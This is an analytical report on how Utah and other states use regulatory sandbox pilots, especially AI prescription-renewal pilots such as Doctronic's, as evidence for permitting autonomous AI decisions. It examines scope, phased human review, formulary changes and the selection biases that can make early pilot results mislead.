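# State and local pilots as evidence for permitting autonomous AI decisions

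## What a state pilot of autonomous AI is, and what it is meant to prove

In January 2026 Utah announced that residents could renew certain prescriptions through an AI system built by Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure, for example, visits the company's website, verifies their identity and existing prescription, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then either authorizes another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug or refers the case to a physician. Utah law allows only a licensed prescriber to give that authorization. Doctronic could offer the service only because the state's licensing agency had promised not to enforce the law against it for twelve months. That promise is in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025.

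A pilot is a time-limited, supervised use of an AI system that existing rules would otherwise forbid or leave unclear. Utah runs its pilots inside a regulatory sandbox, a legal program that lets an agency relax specified rules for chosen participants while it monitors the results. The usual goal is an autonomous decision, one that takes effect without a person approving it first, but pilots seldom begin there. In October 2026, a year after the Doctronic agreement took effect, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy. California and Arizona have handled driverless cars similarly, but under motor vehicle rules rather than through a sandbox.

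The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main reason for these pilot agreements is to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should contain.

### Why states hold this power

States license the people who practice medicine, fill prescriptions and drive cars. They do so under the police power, the general authority over health and safety that the Constitution leaves to them. The Supreme Court upheld state licensing of physicians in 1889, in Dent v. West Virginia. Federal agencies regulate products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicle design.

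Federal law generally regulates the tool and state law the person using it, a division that was easy to keep while the two were separate. An AI that renews prescriptions is software, so it may be a device under federal law, but it also does the work of a prescriber, which state law governs. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty, since federal standards cover the vehicle and state law covers the driving.

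State and federal law both bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own law, and the Doctronic agreement leaves every federal law in force. On the federal side, the company has a signal from the FDA, also reported by the Associated Press, that the agency does not plan to intervene. The FDA could reverse that position, and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

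The argument for letting one state go first is usually traced to Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann. Oklahoma required anyone who wanted to make and sell ice to get a certificate from a state commission, which could refuse if existing plants met the demand. Liebmann built an ice plant in Oklahoma City without a certificate, and the New State Ice Company, which had one, sued to stop him. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement under the Fourteenth Amendment, but Brandeis would have upheld it. He wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory; and try novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country.

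Oklahoma's experiment added a license requirement, whereas Utah's sets one aside, but Brandeis's argument covers both. He wanted courts to leave states free to experiment, but his argument doesn't require a state to measure the results or compare them with anything. The risk still falls on the state's own residents, who in Utah's case are patients.

### Utah's learning laboratory

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce and directed it to run an "artificial intelligence learning laboratory program". The program is meant to research the risks and benefits of AI so that the state can regulate it better, encourage responsible deployment, evaluate current and proposed regulation with AI companies, and recommend legislation. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, with no dissenting votes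 on final passage in either chamber according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, and the changes took effect on May 6.

The program's main instrument is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that sets aside specified rules for one company, one product and one set of tasks. The office cannot grant this relief alone, because the company and the head of the agency that enforces the rules must also sign. For the clinical pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The 2026 amendments added a milder instrument, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI product.

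Each agreement must specify:

- the limits on how the company may use the AI
- the safeguards it must put in place
- the relief that the state grants
- the disclosures the company owes to consumers
- the reporting that allows the office to audit it.

All laws stay in force unless the agreement expressly waives or modifies them. The office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and signing one is not a state endorsement.

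To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise, money and plan to monitor risks, and that the scale of the test suits those risks. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. This standard is sensible for admitting an experiment, but it is low, so admission is very weak evidence that a company's product helps anyone.

The office must audit each participant regularly during its agreement, but the Act doesn't specify how often or what an audit should examine. The first term may not exceed 12 months. The office may then grant up to two 12-month extensions, so a pilot can last up to three years. The original Act allowed only one extension. Before November 30 each year, the office reports to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee on its research agenda, its findings, the agreements it has signed and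 any legislation it recommends. This report is the formal route from a pilot to a permanent rule, because only the legislature or the responsible agency can change a rule.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) removed the statutory requirement that the office work with participants "to establish benchmarks and assess outcomes". The office still negotiates benchmarks and collects results, but under its own procedures and the terms of each contract. This matters for the quality of the evidence because those procedures and terms are easier to change than a statute.

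The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots* lists seven pilots. The table gives their status as of October 2026.

| Company | Task | Signed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Emotional support conversations for students | November 18, 2024 | Expired November 2025 |
| Dentacor | Reading dental X-rays alongside a hygienist | May 31, 2025 | Expired May 2026 |
| Doctronic | Renewing existing prescriptions | October 24, 2025 | Active, first phase; term to October 24, 2026 |
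| Legion Health | Refilling psychiatric medication for stable patients | March 19, 2026 | Approved, not started |
| Nolla Health | Prescribing creams and gels for acne | September 22, 2026 | Active since October 5, 2026 |
| August AI | Refilling maintenance medication | October 2, 2026 | Approved, not started |
| Expect Fitness | Drafting pelvic floor therapy plans | October 2, 2026 | Approved, not started |

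Two health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also signed master agreements in September 2026. The agreements set standing terms for later pilots but do not authorize anything yet.

Not all of the seven pilots aim at autonomous decisions. ElizaChat's app was not supposed to provide therapy, and its agreement gave the company 30 days to fix the problem if a conversation turned into therapy. Dentacor's tool could replace a dentist's supervision only when the hygienist had reached the same conclusion as the tool.

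According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, a 2025 bill extended the Act, and with it the program, to July 1, 2027. Unless that date changes, the Act will expire about three months before Nolla Health's first term ends.

Other states have taken different approaches. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), an approved company may test an AI system without a state license for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, while reporting quarterly to the Department of Information Resources. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox* describes a general sandbox open to new financial products "or other innovations", which could include AI services. Wyoming was preparing a sandbox in January 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership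 for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), but Ungovr's *Wyoming*, an online summary of the state's AI law, lists only narrow criminal statutes.

### Three questions a pilot may answer

A pilot can produce evidence on whether the system worked where it was tried, whether it was better than what people would have had without it, and whether it would work elsewhere. Good evidence on one of these questions may be almost no use for answering another.

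For the blood-pressure patient, "did it work here" means whether the Utah pilot renewed the right drug at the right dose, and renewed nobody who should have seen a doctor. The answer depends on the pilot's internal validity, which is how well its design supports conclusions about the cases it covered, especially about what caused the results.

In April 2026 most members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, and the state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the program was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That is a fair reason to let the pilot continue, but it is not much evidence about the AI. If a physician catches a dangerous renewal, the patient never receives it, so a record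 free of injuries reflects the physician and the AI together. How often physicians overruled the AI, and how serious those cases were, is more informative at this stage.

To judge whether the patient was better off, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened to the same patient without the pilot (the counterfactual). Let Y₁ be the number of days in a year that this patient goes without medication when the AI handles renewals, and Y₀ the number under ordinary arrangements. The pilot's effect on this patient is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both numbers for one person, so the evaluator has to estimate the average Y₀ from other people, such as patients in a similar county or patients of the same clinics a year earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilot patients average 3 missed days and comparison patients average 10. The estimated effect is 7 fewer missed days, but this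 estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike. A count of renewals completed within minutes gives no information about Y₀.

Ordinary care may also be less thorough than it sounds. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic wrote that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. The company has an interest in that claim, but if it is true, an AI that asks about side effects every time could make some mistakes and still improve on ordinary care. The same AI could be worse for a patient whose doctor would have used the renewal to check blood pressure and order a kidney test.

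External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places and conditions. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Where patients wait weeks for an appointment, fast prescription renewals may prevent many missed doses. In a city where clinics renew prescriptions the same day, most of that benefit would disappear, even if the software performed as well. Early results may also not hold in Utah itself after the early phases, once spot checks replace the review of every case.

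The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for public reports comparing how often the AI and its human reviewers disagree with how often human reviewers disagree with one another. It also calls for an annual report on measured health benefits, the groups that gained most and obstacles to wider adoption. It does not call for a similar comparison for the benefits, so a company could report that patients took their medicine more regularly without showing that the AI was the reason. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the office acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence on benefits, having left most outcome measures to later phases.

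### Testing, demonstrating and promoting

How much anyone learns from a pilot also depends on whether the people running it are prepared for it to fail. If the pilot is a test, they state beforehand which results would count against the system, and they publish those results if they occur. If it is a demonstration, they want to show that something can be done, often under favorable conditions, and they respond to a bad outcome by making repairs and trying again. If it is promotion, a company or a state can get publicity just from running the pilot, whatever the results.

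The documents on the Doctronic pilot describe it as both a test and a demonstration. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing called every agreement "a controlled test" and denied that the state had any interest in a company's financial success. Doctronic's own proposal describes a trial program "to demonstrate" that its AI can automate routine refills. The Utah Department of Commerce's January announcement described a groundbreaking partnership meant to demonstrate that AI can improve adherence, prevent avoidable hospital visits and reduce spending. The office had no results on any of those benefits at the time. In the same announcement, the company's co-chief executive said he hoped other states would follow Utah's lead.

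The Act also requires the same program to both evaluate regulation and encourage deployment. There are some protections against promotion; for example, Doctronic may not mention its agreement in advertising without the office's written approval.

The Utah pilots can fail on safety, but it is hard to see what finding would make them fail on benefit. A company typically has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its system before it can move to lighter supervision, and missing a benchmark stops the advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But the Act sets no level of improvement that a pilot must show before the office recommends a new rule. The January announcement included a promise to track adherence and costs, but no definition of a disappointing result.

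## Setting the limits of the pilot

A pilot's results describe only the cases it includes, so its designer must first set its scope, meaning the tasks, users, places, conditions and degree of autonomy it permits. For a clinical pilot, the designer must specify the task, patients, drugs, place, duration, information available to the AI, and how far the AI may act before a person checks its work. Doctronic's agreement with Utah covers all of these, some much more precisely than others.

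### What Doctronic's AI may do

Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI may renew an existing prescription but may not start a drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan. The agreement gives no regulatory relief for Doctronic's other services, such as its free health chatbot and its $39 video visits with physicians.

Most members of the state's medical board doubted that renewal is such a narrow task. In the letter asking for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a prescriber uses each refill to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. An AI that cannot change a dose can only renew the prescription or pass the case on, so the difficult part is recognizing patients who need something different. Physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring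 patients in for checkups on other problems, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. Doctronic may grant only a limited number of refills before the patient sees a clinician, but the agreement doesn't give the number.

Patients must be Utah residents, consent to take part, and prove their identity to a federal standard through a commercial verification service. The agreement does not list groups of patients to exclude, such as pregnant women or people who have just left the hospital.

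An attached formulary (the list of permitted drugs) covers 192 drugs in nine classes. Many are long-term treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes or depression. The signed list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and a cough-and-cold combination. The agreement excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them.

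The prescriptions must go to pharmacists licensed in Utah. Doctronic's proposal relied heavily on the shortage of rural doctors, but the agreement doesn't reserve the service for rural counties or set a minimum number of rural patients. The twelve-month term runs from the date of signing, so the weeks of preparation before the first patient used up part of it.

The AI's information comes from three places. The patient first uploads a photograph of an old prescription label or pill bottle, and the system matches the name to the verified identity and reads the drug and dose. If the match fails, the patient gets an email address for technical support, not a physician. The system then queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, and sends the case to a Utah-licensed provider if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Finally, it questions the patient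 about:

- the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
- the condition that the drug treats
- whether the drug is working
- new side effects
- other medicines and supplements that could interact with it
- recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

Most of this depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to disclose. A patient may know they had a blood test without knowing that the result was abnormal.

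Escalation rules limit what the AI may decide by requiring it to hand some cases to a human professional. It must do so when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The agreement doesn't specify the thresholds, so in practice the company determines much of the pilot's scope.

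### Three phases of review

The signed agreement loosens human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI can send the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and there is also a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

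A physician's name appears on the prescription in all three phases, but after the first phase that physician may not have seen the case before the patient gets the drug. The licensing division agreed not to take action against clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals.

Later accounts of the phases differ. In its April 2026 reply to the medical board, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing described the same sequence but gave no patient counts, saying only that the AI must show consistent safety before moving on. By October 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had changed the rule for leaving phase one so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office described the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the threshold in the signed agreement was a number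 of patients. A patient with four prescriptions, who counts once under the agreement, could therefore count four times under the office's description.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives the threshold of 250 renewals for each drug class but then goes straight to a random sample of about 10%, leaving out the phase in which physicians review every case afterwards. The office's list of contract changes doesn't include dropping that phase, so the summary is probably incomplete.

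Counting reviewed prescriptions by medication group is a clear improvement over a single count for all medications. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals (an invented figure), physicians would see only about five blood thinner prescriptions among the first 250 under a single count, and the AI could then start renewing blood thinners without prior review. If the new groups match the formulary's nine classes, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could leave phase one. But a single class can include drugs with very different risks. The formulary puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, so a group could reach 250 with mostly aspirin prescriptions.

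### Narrower drugs and a broader task

Legion Health's agreement covers the same task as Doctronic's, but for a much smaller set of drugs and patients. Its AI may renew maintenance drugs for mental health, mainly antidepressants. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the exclusions include antipsychotics, lithium, sedatives such as benzodiazepines, and any drug that needs new lab work or heart monitoring for safe renewal. Patients must live in Utah and be physically there. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that they must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospitalization in the past year.

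Legion's AI must also hand the case to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These triggers are more specific than Doctronic's, and an outside reviewer could test each one.

Eleven of the 13 Legion drugs that TechRepublic names are also on Doctronic's signed formulary, including sertraline and fluoxetine. A patient who takes sertraline and left a psychiatric hospital six months ago cannot use Legion's service. Doctronic's agreement does not expressly exclude that patient, though Doctronic's AI might still escalate the case. If both pilots report results for sertraline, those results will describe different kinds of patients.

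Nolla Health's pilot lets an AI assess acne and issue new prescriptions, which neither of the renewal pilots allows, but it uses safer drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can select only from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured clinical data. The service is for adults and offers only creams and gels. It excludes severe acne and, according to the office, pregnant and breastfeeding patients. Choosing the wrong cream will usually do much less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, which makes it easier to justify giving the AI a broader task.

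All three pilots begin with review before issue, as the table shows.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Continuing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Sample each week |

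Legion must also reach set rates of agreement with its reviewers before each step. The table's entry for Nolla follows ASCO AI in Oncology. The office gives a different general description of pilots that start new treatments, in which two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews follow, and then a monthly audit covers at least 10% of cases. The signed agreement determines what Nolla must do, not either summary.

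### What narrow limits cost

Narrow limits keep the AI away from the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and they also make the results easier to interpret. When a pilot pools very different drugs, the overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one of them. In a hypothetical pilot where blood thinners make up 5% of renewals, an AI could be wrong on 10% of those renewals and about 0.5% of the rest, yet have an overall error rate of about 1%. This problem is much smaller in a pilot confined to one kind of drug.

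The disadvantage is that the evidence covers only cases within those limits. If Legion's pilot goes perfectly, Utah will have good evidence about renewing certain antidepressants for stable patients who already have a psychiatrist, but almost none about lithium or about people who recently left a hospital. A law that then let AI renew "psychiatric medication" would go well beyond what the pilot had tested.

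The limits can also exclude the people the pilot was meant to help. In its case for the Legion agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited up to 500,000 residents who lack adequate access to behavioral health care. But Legion requires a treatment plan from a psychiatrist, which people who cannot find a psychiatrist don't have. The pilot may save time for patients already in care and free some clinicians' time for others, but it doesn't directly test the service on people who have no care.

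Before enrolling patients, a pilot's designer can write down the claim that a good result would support. For the Doctronic pilot, the claim would specify the version of the AI, the drugs, the patients, the information available and the level of human review. If the rule the state hopes to change covers much more than that claim, the pilot needs a wider scope or the state needs to propose a narrower change.

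### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

The hardest argument over Doctronic's scope has been about patient information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full health record may also show declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. It could also show a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking an antidepressant, which a prescriber would want to know before renewing the prescription.

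In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared three options for the pilot in a policy memorandum. Option A would let the AI renew a prescription only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps, but patients could decline both, and Doctronic would record their reasons. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended Option B.

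The office argued that the rule would limit access because many people have no record to retrieve. The memorandum includes an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those patients could have used Option A by taking the free appointment. The rule would have excluded people who refused the appointment or couldn't manage one, and the office did not estimate how many people that would be.

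The office also compared the AI with ordinary care, in which clinicians often make decisions with incomplete information. Clinicians covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. These comparisons are fair up to a point, and the office acknowledged their limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's main business. Doctronic's renewals can continue for months, while an emergency refill only covers a gap in supply.

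The office's weakest argument was that the formulary had already excluded the drugs for which a record would matter most. The same memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the formulary. It also proposes new safeguards for several drugs still on the list:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding and other warning signs before every refill. Patients would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that.
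- For steroids such as prednisone, the AI could not renew short courses on its own. Long-term prednisone patients would see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

The office could hardly need these conditions if the formulary had already dealt with the problem.

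Physician review in phase one is a better reason to delay a strict rule, but only while it lasts. It also protects patients less than it sounds, because a reviewer who sees only the patient's answers and the pharmacy history cannot catch a problem that appears only in the health record.

Option B is defensible for lower-risk drugs as long as physicians review every renewal. For drugs whose renewal depends on recent test results, there is a strong case for requiring the record or an appointment, especially once physicians stop reviewing each renewal beforehand. The office's drug-by-drug safeguards fit the evidence better than any of its three general options.

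Option B would produce useful data on why patients decline to share their records, but not on whether missing records led to worse decisions. To test that, the office could ask reviewing physicians to decide from the AI's information alone, then open the record and decide again. The share of decisions that changed, broken down by drug, would show how much the record mattered, at least for patients whose records Doctronic could retrieve.

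The memorandum also called for removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several drugs on the formulary. Utah clinicians had reviewed the formulary before launch and recommended removing some drugs, but flecainide stayed on it.

By October 2026 the office had removed flecainide and butalbital from the formulary. Butalbital, a barbiturate sedative that can cause dependence, was on the original formulary as part of a headache drug with acetaminophen and caffeine. Doctronic had proposed a pilot focused on drugs with low potential for abuse. In its published list of contract changes, the office gave no reason for either removal and did not mention the health-record condition or the new safeguards for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone.

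### When a change needs new evidence

The formulary changes were visible because the formulary is part of the contract. A pilot's scope can also drift without any change to the contract's wording.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement, includes regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and continued training of the AI on clinical outcomes. The head of the office must approve amendments to the proposal in writing, but the company could reasonably treat these changes as already approved because the proposal describes them. The agreement doesn't identify a model version or expressly require Doctronic to report a new one. The AI that issues prescriptions in phase three could therefore differ substantially from the one physicians checked in phase one.

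Changing the escalation settings would also change the scope. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the company relaxed the settings and the share rose to 85%, the AI would approve 13 more cases in every 100, all of which it would previously have held back. Physicians' agreement with its earlier approvals would be weak evidence that it was right about these more doubtful cases.

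The company may have a financial reason to make that change. The office says companies gain nothing under its agreements by escalating less, but Dinsmore says patients pay $4 per renewal, and a physician's time probably costs more.

A sensible rule is that a change needs new evidence if it could alter the AI's decision in a case it already handles, or let it decide a case that used to go to a person or fall outside the pilot. California applies a similar principle when driverless-car companies seek to change the terms of their permits. For a prescribing pilot, the rule would work as follows:

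- **Removing a drug or escalating more cases.** The company can do this immediately. The evaluator should recalculate earlier results without the cases that no longer qualify.
- **Replacing or retraining the model.** The company runs the new version on stored cases, and physicians examine every case where its decision differs from the old one. The new version might also ask different questions, and stored conversations cannot show how patients would have answered them. Physicians should therefore review a fixed number of live cases before issue as well.
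- **Escalating fewer cases.** Physicians review the newly admitted cases before issue until there are enough to judge them separately.
- **Adding a drug or a type of patient.** The addition starts in phase one, whatever the rest of the pilot has achieved.

Utah's current rule may not meet the last of these conditions. Medication groups advance as a whole, so a drug added to a group that has already left phase one could skip prior review.

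The rule also depends on knowing which system made each decision. Doctronic already has to log every decision point for review. Adding the model version, the escalation settings and the current formulary to each entry would take little extra work, and it would let an evaluator separate the results before a change from those after it.

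## Who and what ends up in the pilot

The agreement determines which renewals Doctronic's AI may handle, but the ones it actually handles also depend on Utah's decision to offer the waiver, Doctronic's decision to apply, which patients sign up, and which of their requests the AI passes to physicians. Any of these steps can cause a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the places, companies, users or cases in a pilot differ from those outside it. For example, an error rate of 1% can be accurate for the renewals in the pilot but much too low for the renewals that a new law would cover.

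### States that volunteer

Only a few states besides Utah and Texas have moved to allow this kind of pilot. Connecticut's legislature adopted a bill creating an AI sandbox, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Delaware was still at the drafting stage at the time of *Testing the Future of AI*, a survey by the law firm Manatt. Oregon has been more restrictive, barring AI from using certain licensed medical titles, such as registered nurse, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*.

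Pilots in volunteer states will probably make an AI look safer than it would be elsewhere. Utah has an office whose staff know the product, meet the company every month and can end the agreement at any time. A state without such an office would probably notice problems later and take longer to correct them.

The bias in measured benefits is harder to predict. If a state volunteers because its patients wait a long time for doctors, its pilot will probably show a larger benefit than other states would get. If it volunteers because it already has good online health services, its pilot could show a smaller one.

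### Companies that choose the state

Doctronic approached Utah about the pilot. Its co-founder and co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and a record of being friendly to technology. He also described the state's officials as data-driven and collaborative. These are sensible reasons to choose a regulator, but they are also reasons to expect a smoother pilot than in a state the company would have avoided. Driverless-car companies have similarly been able to choose among states competing to attract them.

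Doctronic also chose the task. Its executives said they had picked a pilot that minimizes risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then screens applicants through an eight-step process that includes a short proposal, a second proposal of typically 20 to 50 pages, and a review by outside experts. The company must also provide a demonstration of the product, which the office can attack to find weaknesses. This screening protects patients, but a company that passes it is probably more careful than the average company that would enter the market under a general law.

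A treatment tested by carefully chosen providers can have worse results when others adopt it. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large 1990s trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better with medication. If Utah used Doctronic's results to let any company's AI renew prescriptions, it would be assuming that the other companies were as good as Doctronic.

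The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), which is broadly favorable to the program, warns that waivers for individual companies risk preferential treatment and are hard to scale because of the paperwork. It recommends instead granting waivers to any company that meets a performance benchmark. That would admit a wider range of companies, but the state would have to set the first benchmarks using data from the companies it had already selected.

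### Patients who complete the sign-up

People who are comfortable with smartphones and keep their paperwork are more likely to get through Doctronic's identity check and label upload. The signed formulary includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease, and many patients who take them would struggle with these steps. Patients who can complete the sign-up are probably also better at answering the AI's questions, so the AI should make mistakes less often with them than it would with all patients on the same drugs.

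The pilot may also attract harder cases than usual. Someone whose doctor refuses to renew a drug without a blood test has a particular reason to try the AI. So does someone who has had no regular doctor for years and may have an undiagnosed condition.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged "an unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason it could not yet be confident about the pilot's safety and effectiveness. Determining even the direction of this bias would require data on people who don't sign up. The office postponed some measures to later phases, including the effects on specific groups of patients.

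Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients coming back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If an evaluator counts renewals, these patients count several times. People who had a bad first experience are also less likely to return, so satisfied patients will make up a growing share of the record.

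Self-selection probably inflates the measured benefit too. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) covers 123 randomized trials of nudges, which are light-touch ways of encouraging a behavior, and two large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. The effects tended to be smaller among people with little initial motivation than among moderately motivated people. A renewal service differs somewhat from a nudge, but patients who seek one out already want their medicine. The service may do less for people who have drifted away from treatment, who probably account for many of the missed doses Utah hopes to prevent.

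### Cases the AI keeps

Any error rate for the AI's approvals covers only the cases it did not escalate, which were 72% of the total in the first five months. The escalation rules are meant to remove difficult cases, so the AI looks better than it would if it had to decide every request.

The company can also change which cases the AI decides itself instead of escalating. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, and Oskowitz said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. But the state's data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

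Suppose the AI receives 1,000 requests, approves 720 and escalates 280. Physicians consider 31% of those escalations, or about 87, too cautious, so the company retunes the system to approve 87 more requests. The table uses invented error rates of 1% for the requests the AI already approved and 5% for the new approvals.

| | Approvals | Error rate | Expected wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retuning | 720 | 1% | 7.2 |
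| Newly approved | 87 | 5% | 4.4 |
| After retuning | 807 | about 1.4% | 11.6 |

Approvals rise by 12%, but wrong approvals rise by 60%, which no review of the original 720 could have predicted.

It makes sense to assume a high error rate even for the 87 requests that physicians thought the AI could have approved, because the physicians identified them after looking at each case, and the AI would have to identify them itself. With looser settings, it would probably miss some of them and approve some of the 193 requests that physicians agreed it should escalate. Nobody can know how many until the company tests the new settings.

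Retuning may still be worthwhile. Patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026), but some will give up before the visit and miss doses. Preventing those missed doses could justify a few more minor errors, but probably not a few more wrongly renewed blood thinners.

### How early sites misled in the Opower trials

The best evidence on how much early sites can mislead comes from energy conservation. The company Opower works with electric utilities to mail households a report that compares their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and offers tips for saving energy. Because the utilities chose at random which households received the reports, each trial gave a reliable estimate of the effect on the customers in it. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 trials, covering 8.6 million households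 at 58 utilities.

Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the average effect in the next 101. In the first ten, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used two methods to adjust this figure for differences between the early and later households, such as house size and electric heating. The methods predicted average savings of about 1.9% and 1.7% at the later sites, but the actual average was 1.26%.

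The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, an error of roughly a third to a half of the true effect. For a national program, that error would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. One adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heat responded more strongly and were more common at the later sites, so the method predicted larger savings there, but the actual savings were smaller.

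Allcott also states what would have to be true for such a prediction to work. Let τₛ(x) be the average effect at site s on people with characteristics x, and let Dₛ be 1 for a site in the early sample and 0 for a later one. Then, over a large number of sites:

E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0]

In words, similar people must respond the same way on average in the early and later sites. Adding sites does not make this true if they all join for similar reasons. This matters for prescribing pilots because Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle has noted similar relief programs in Texas and Wyoming. Good results in four volunteer states would be better evidence than in one, but they could all overstate the results to expect elsewhere.

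The Opower bias had several causes. Utilities in richer, more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and had smaller effects. The founders contacted 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten, starting with people they knew, and had little idea where the reports would work best. The early results could be biased upward without anyone deliberately choosing favorable sites. The utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in effects from earlier to later sites.

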